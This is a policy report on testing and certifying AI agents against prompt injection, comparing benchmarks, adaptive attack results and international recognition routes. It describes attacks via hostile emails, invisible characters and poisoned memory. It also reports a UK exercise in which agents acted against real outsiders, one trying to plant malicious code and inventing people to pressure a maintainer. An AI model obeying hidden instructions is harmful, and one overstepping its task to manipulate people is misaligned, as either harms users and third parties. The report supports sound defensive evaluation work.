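*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios, reports results for 19 models in 41,824 test runs. A substantial share of the attacks worked, and more capable models were not necessarily more resistant. Chatbot safety filters also performed poorly against instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings. A certificate for a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that an agent using the same model and filter is secure.

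The most worrying results for certification come from Google DeepMind. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that leading models had beaten the older fixed tests by mid-2025. The researchers then had AI models search for new attacks in 100 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted all of the first 150 attempts.

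| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon appeared to resist every attack until it was tested against an attacker as capable as itself. Given up to 320 attempts instead of 150, that attacker succeeded in about a third of the scenarios.

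These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google puts around its Gemini models. Their attacks also aimed at harmless actions, such as adding an unrelated entry to a health log, which a model has less reason to refuse than a theft. In a smaller experiment on AgentDojo, they left the defences around Gemini 3.6 Flash on, and the attacks succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios, though with a different attacker and far fewer attempts.

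### When a certificate goes out of date

Suppose the Munich laboratory had tested an office agent that runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and had used the same model to attack it. If the results matched the table, the laboratory would certify that the agent resisted attacks in 73% of scenarios. Once attackers could use Gemini 4 Argon, the figure would fall to 34%, even though the agent was unchanged.

Results on a fixed set of hostile emails, by contrast, tend to improve with time, because developers learn what is in the set and train their models to resist it. Later versions then pass even if a new attack would fool them. The gap between 11% and 81% in CAISI's study shows how misleading a fixed set can be, since both figures are for the same model.

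Fixed tests are still useful because they take few resources to run, other laboratories can repeat them exactly, and an agent that fails one is clearly unsafe. They can also show whether an update has brought back an old weakness. But a certificate based on a fixed test could state only that the agent resisted a specific set of attacks on a given date, with a given number of attempts at each.

Continuous assessment could help with part of the problem. In January 2026 ETSI published TS 104 008, a specification for AI systems that change over time, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026). The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS describes it as a replacement for one-off audits. That would suit the office agent, which may get a new model or tool every few months. However, an assessor who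 only watched for changes in the agent would not notice that attackers had improved, so assessors also have to update the attacks they test with.

Continuous assessment also complicates recognition. A Chinese regulator could read one report from a Munich laboratory and decide whether to accept it, but accepting a continuous process would also mean relying on the laboratory's future work.

### How the choice of test changes the result

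Two competent laboratories can get very different results for the same agent, even on the same day. For example, in *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test*, Tencent Zhuque Lab, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, ran 14,560 tests on an early version of DeepSeek's open-source software for building agents, without extra protection. Overall, between 5% and 6% of the attacks fully succeeded, but the rate varied widely with the design of the test.

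| What differed | Lower success rate | Higher success rate |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack had to achieve | 2.5% when the agent had to use a sensitive tool | 35.7% when it only had to write a certain answer |
| How the agent received invisible characters | 0% as plain text | 25.5% inside a real file |
| Who judged the results, with partial successes included | 7.6% by fixed rules | 12.6% by an AI model |

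If a standard allowed a success rate of up to 5%, this software would pass a test that counted only harmful actions and fail one that counted answers. The first row matters most for comparisons with China's existing tests, which examine answers. If a laboratory combined both kinds of task, the total would depend mostly on how many of each it included.

Tencent's results also differ sharply from Google's, where attacks on a DeepSeek model succeeded in almost every scenario. The two sets of results are compatible because Google tested a different version of the model and let a strong attacker try many times. But a reader who saw only "5%" on one certificate and "99%" on another could not tell this.

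National AI institutes have been working on these differences together. In 2025 several of them, including those of Singapore, Japan and Britain, jointly tested agents. Singapore led tests in several languages on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on cybersecurity. The aim was mainly to understand how the choice of method affects results, not to rank models.

Language could easily matter for the office agent. A model may detect a hostile instruction in English but miss the same one in Latvian, because it was trained on fewer Latvian examples. A test in English and Chinese would then be a poor guide for a company that buys timber around the Baltic. Translation can also accidentally make a test easier or harder, for example if the hostile text reads awkwardly and stands out from the rest of the email.

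The institutes belong to a network whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 they completed their first guide to good practice in testing and discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member, so the network can bring American and European methods closer to each other but not to Chinese ones.

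### Routes to recognition

Several international bodies and agreements could help a test count abroad. They differ in membership and in what members accept from one another.

| Route | Who takes part | What they share or accept | Does it cover agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | National standards bodies, including those of the United States, China and European countries | Guidance on security threats to AI | As AI systems, like any other |
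| ITU | Almost every government, and many companies | Technical reports and recommendations | Yes, in work due from late 2027 |
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Technical documents | Yes, in China Mobile's draft |
| Common Criteria arrangement | More than thirty countries, including the United States and many EU members, but not China | Certificates for the security of products | Only if someone evaluates an agent as a product |
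| Bilateral agreements | Two governments, or the EU and another government | Whatever the two sides agree on | Sometimes, through shared work on testing |

ISO/IEC 27090 is the obvious place for the three sides to agree on terms, because all of them can take part in writing it. CEN and CENELEC have already adapted their definition of data poisoning from a draft of it. But ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so no laboratory can certify an agent against it. Companies can get a certificate for another joint standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how an organisation manages AI, so the maker of the office agent could hold that certificate and still sell an agent that follows instructions in hostile emails.

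A project at the UN's telecommunication agency is closer to what a testing laboratory needs. ITU-T's *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent* (2025) is a planned technical report with indicators and recommended tests for an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions. Its four supporters are all Chinese: China Telecom, China Mobile, the phone maker Vivo and CAICT. The project's contacts include ETSI, the IETF, ISO/IEC and the CEN-CENELEC committee on AI, so Europeans at least have a way to comment. The report will not be binding, and its target date is December 2027.

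The same agency also works on agents' digital identities. An expert quoted by ITU warned that there was "absolutely no model" for securing agents in an interoperable way, and that existing solutions came from individual providers.

China Mobile's IETF draft is at an even earlier stage. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one expires on 6 January 2027 unless it is renewed. Its intended status is informational. Even if the IETF published it, another body would have to test agents and certify laboratories, because the IETF does neither.

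The Common Criteria arrangement is the only one in the table set up so that members accept each other's security certificates. It works well for products such as smart cards and firewalls, which have a fixed design and a clear list of functions. Members accept certificates up to a fairly basic level of scrutiny, or under a profile they have agreed on for that type of product. An agent would need a profile that defined which attacks it must resist, and members would face the same disagreements about pass marks that ETSI and CEN-CENELEC do. A certificate also covers a particular version of a product, while the model behind an agent may change every few months.

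Most bilateral agreements on AI do not involve certificates. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share good practice in evaluation, explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges, and work together on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). This could lead the two countries to trust each other's test results, but neither has promised to accept them.

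Article 39 of the AI Act lets an assessor from outside the EU do the work of a European one if the EU has an agreement with the assessor's country and the assessor meets equivalent requirements. Under such an agreement, an American laboratory could assess an agent for the European market using European rules. The benefit would be limited at first, because the providers of most high-risk systems on the Act's list assess their own systems and do not need an outside laboratory.

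*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI the same month, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Neither development creates a way to recognise a test of an office agent abroad, but the dialogue gives the US and Chinese governments a place to discuss one.

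### Obstacles

The three sides test agents for different things. China tests for prohibited content, which an American certificate could hardly cover. China Mobile's draft also covers content, and one of its metrics requires the agent's algorithm to be on the public register. A foreign agent that had never applied for registration would lose points on that metric even if it resisted every attack. An assessor could still accept foreign results for hidden instructions and poisoned memory and test content separately, but a single certificate could not cover everything.

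Access to the system is a harder problem. A test in which the attacker knows everything requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and companies guard these closely. The amount of access can change the result. When Kurakin and colleagues let the attacker read the target's reasoning, the share of scenarios in which the model resisted fell from 73% to 61% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 100% to 92% for Gemini 4 Argon. A company might give its own government's laboratory more access than it gives a foreign one, and the foreign laboratory would then tend to rate the agent as more secure.

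China's proposed export controls could widen this gap. In October 2026 China published a draft list of controlled AI technologies that includes some for agents. The controls would apply to deploying a restricted model abroad, but not to using it through a website or programming interface. The Munich laboratory could still send hostile emails to a Chinese agent over the internet, but it might not be able to get a copy to examine on its own computers. Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt, so the effect on models like DeepSeek's would be smaller.

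Rules on sending data abroad matter less for tests than for real incidents. AgentDojo uses invented mail and bank accounts, so a laboratory can share the records with other countries without harming anyone's privacy. A log of the actual Lindqvist attack would contain the manager's correspondence and the names of suppliers. European and Chinese law both restrict sending such personal data abroad. The company could remove the names, but investigators might then lose details that explain why the agent trusted the email.

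Distrust between governments may be the biggest obstacle, because governments can also use test results as political arguments. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models and found them easier to hijack than leading American ones. Google's results also suggest this, but Chinese officials would have reason to be wary of findings from an American agency and an American competitor. Such wariness exists within countries too. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to test each other's public models in 2026.

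A British test from the summer of 2026 shows another reason for caution. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity exercise for agents 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations clearly outside the exercise. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented several people to pressure the person in charge, who refused the code.

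The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, and it found no actual harm. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models took the 19 actions, both said that the conditions did not represent normal use. A foreign laboratory could expect the same objection from any company whose agent did badly. The laboratory's government would also have to consider who would be responsible if an agent under test attacked somebody in a third country.

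Accreditation reduces the distrust a little. Bodies that check the competence of laboratories in the United States, Europe and China already accept each other's accreditation under an international arrangement. If the Munich laboratory were accredited for a method, a Chinese customer would have some assurance that its staff could carry it out properly. But somebody first has to write a method for testing agents that an accreditation body can check.

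### Sharing tests without sharing certificates

Test methods already spread between countries more easily than certificates do. CAISI took AgentDojo, a framework from Switzerland, improved it with British help and published its changes for anyone to use. In China Mobile's draft, Han and colleagues cite both AgentDojo and CAISI's study, and they want their simulated attacks to cover every category in OWASP's agentic top ten. ETSI has compared EN 304 223 with NIST's Cyber AI Profile and Singapore's guidelines for AI security, and it says experts from ITU and ISO/IEC committees contributed to the standard.

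None of this required a government to give up the right to decide what may be sold. Accepting a certificate means accepting someone else's decision that an agent is secure enough, but a regulator who accepts only the evidence can apply a stricter limit, ignore results that do not matter locally, or repeat some of the tests.

For that to work, the evidence must be detailed enough. Han and colleagues warn that a score on its own can mislead people into treating one version's result as proof for a whole product line, and they recommend publishing the test's target, environment and limits alongside it. Based on the results above, a useful record for the office agent would include at least the following.

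| Detail to record | Why a foreign assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| Version of the model and the agent's software | An update can change the result |
| Tools, permissions and safeguards | The test may have covered a safer or weaker set-up than the one on sale |
| The attacker's skill and access | A stronger attacker, or one who can see the agent's reasoning, succeeds more often |
| Number of attempts per scenario | Success becomes more likely with repetition |
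| Results for each hostile task | An average can hide a rare but very harmful failure |
| Language and file formats | An agent may resist an attack in one form and obey it in another |
| Method of judging success | Fixed rules and AI judges can disagree |

The attacks are harder to share. If a laboratory publishes them, criminals can use them and developers can train their models to pass, but nobody else can repeat the test if the attacks stay secret. Kurakin and colleagues had trouble comparing their results with earlier work because most researchers had withheld their attack software for fear of misuse. Han and colleagues also forbid direct public disclosure of new attack chains an evaluator discovers.

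Laboratories could avoid much of this problem by sharing the scenarios and scoring rules while each writes its own attacks. The Munich laboratory would publish the invented mailbox, the honest tasks and the definition of a successful theft, but keep its hostile emails private. A laboratory in Beijing could then add its own hostile emails to the same mailbox and test the agent over the internet. If the agent did about as well as in Munich, the Chinese regulator would have a good reason to trust the rest of the German evidence. If it did much worse, the Beijing test would have found a weakness that the Munich laboratory missed, and the two laboratories could report it privately to the agent's maker.

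This would save the maker less money than mutual recognition, because every country could still ask for more tests. The maker would also have to let foreign testers attack its agent repeatedly, which many providers' terms of use forbid unless the provider has given permission.
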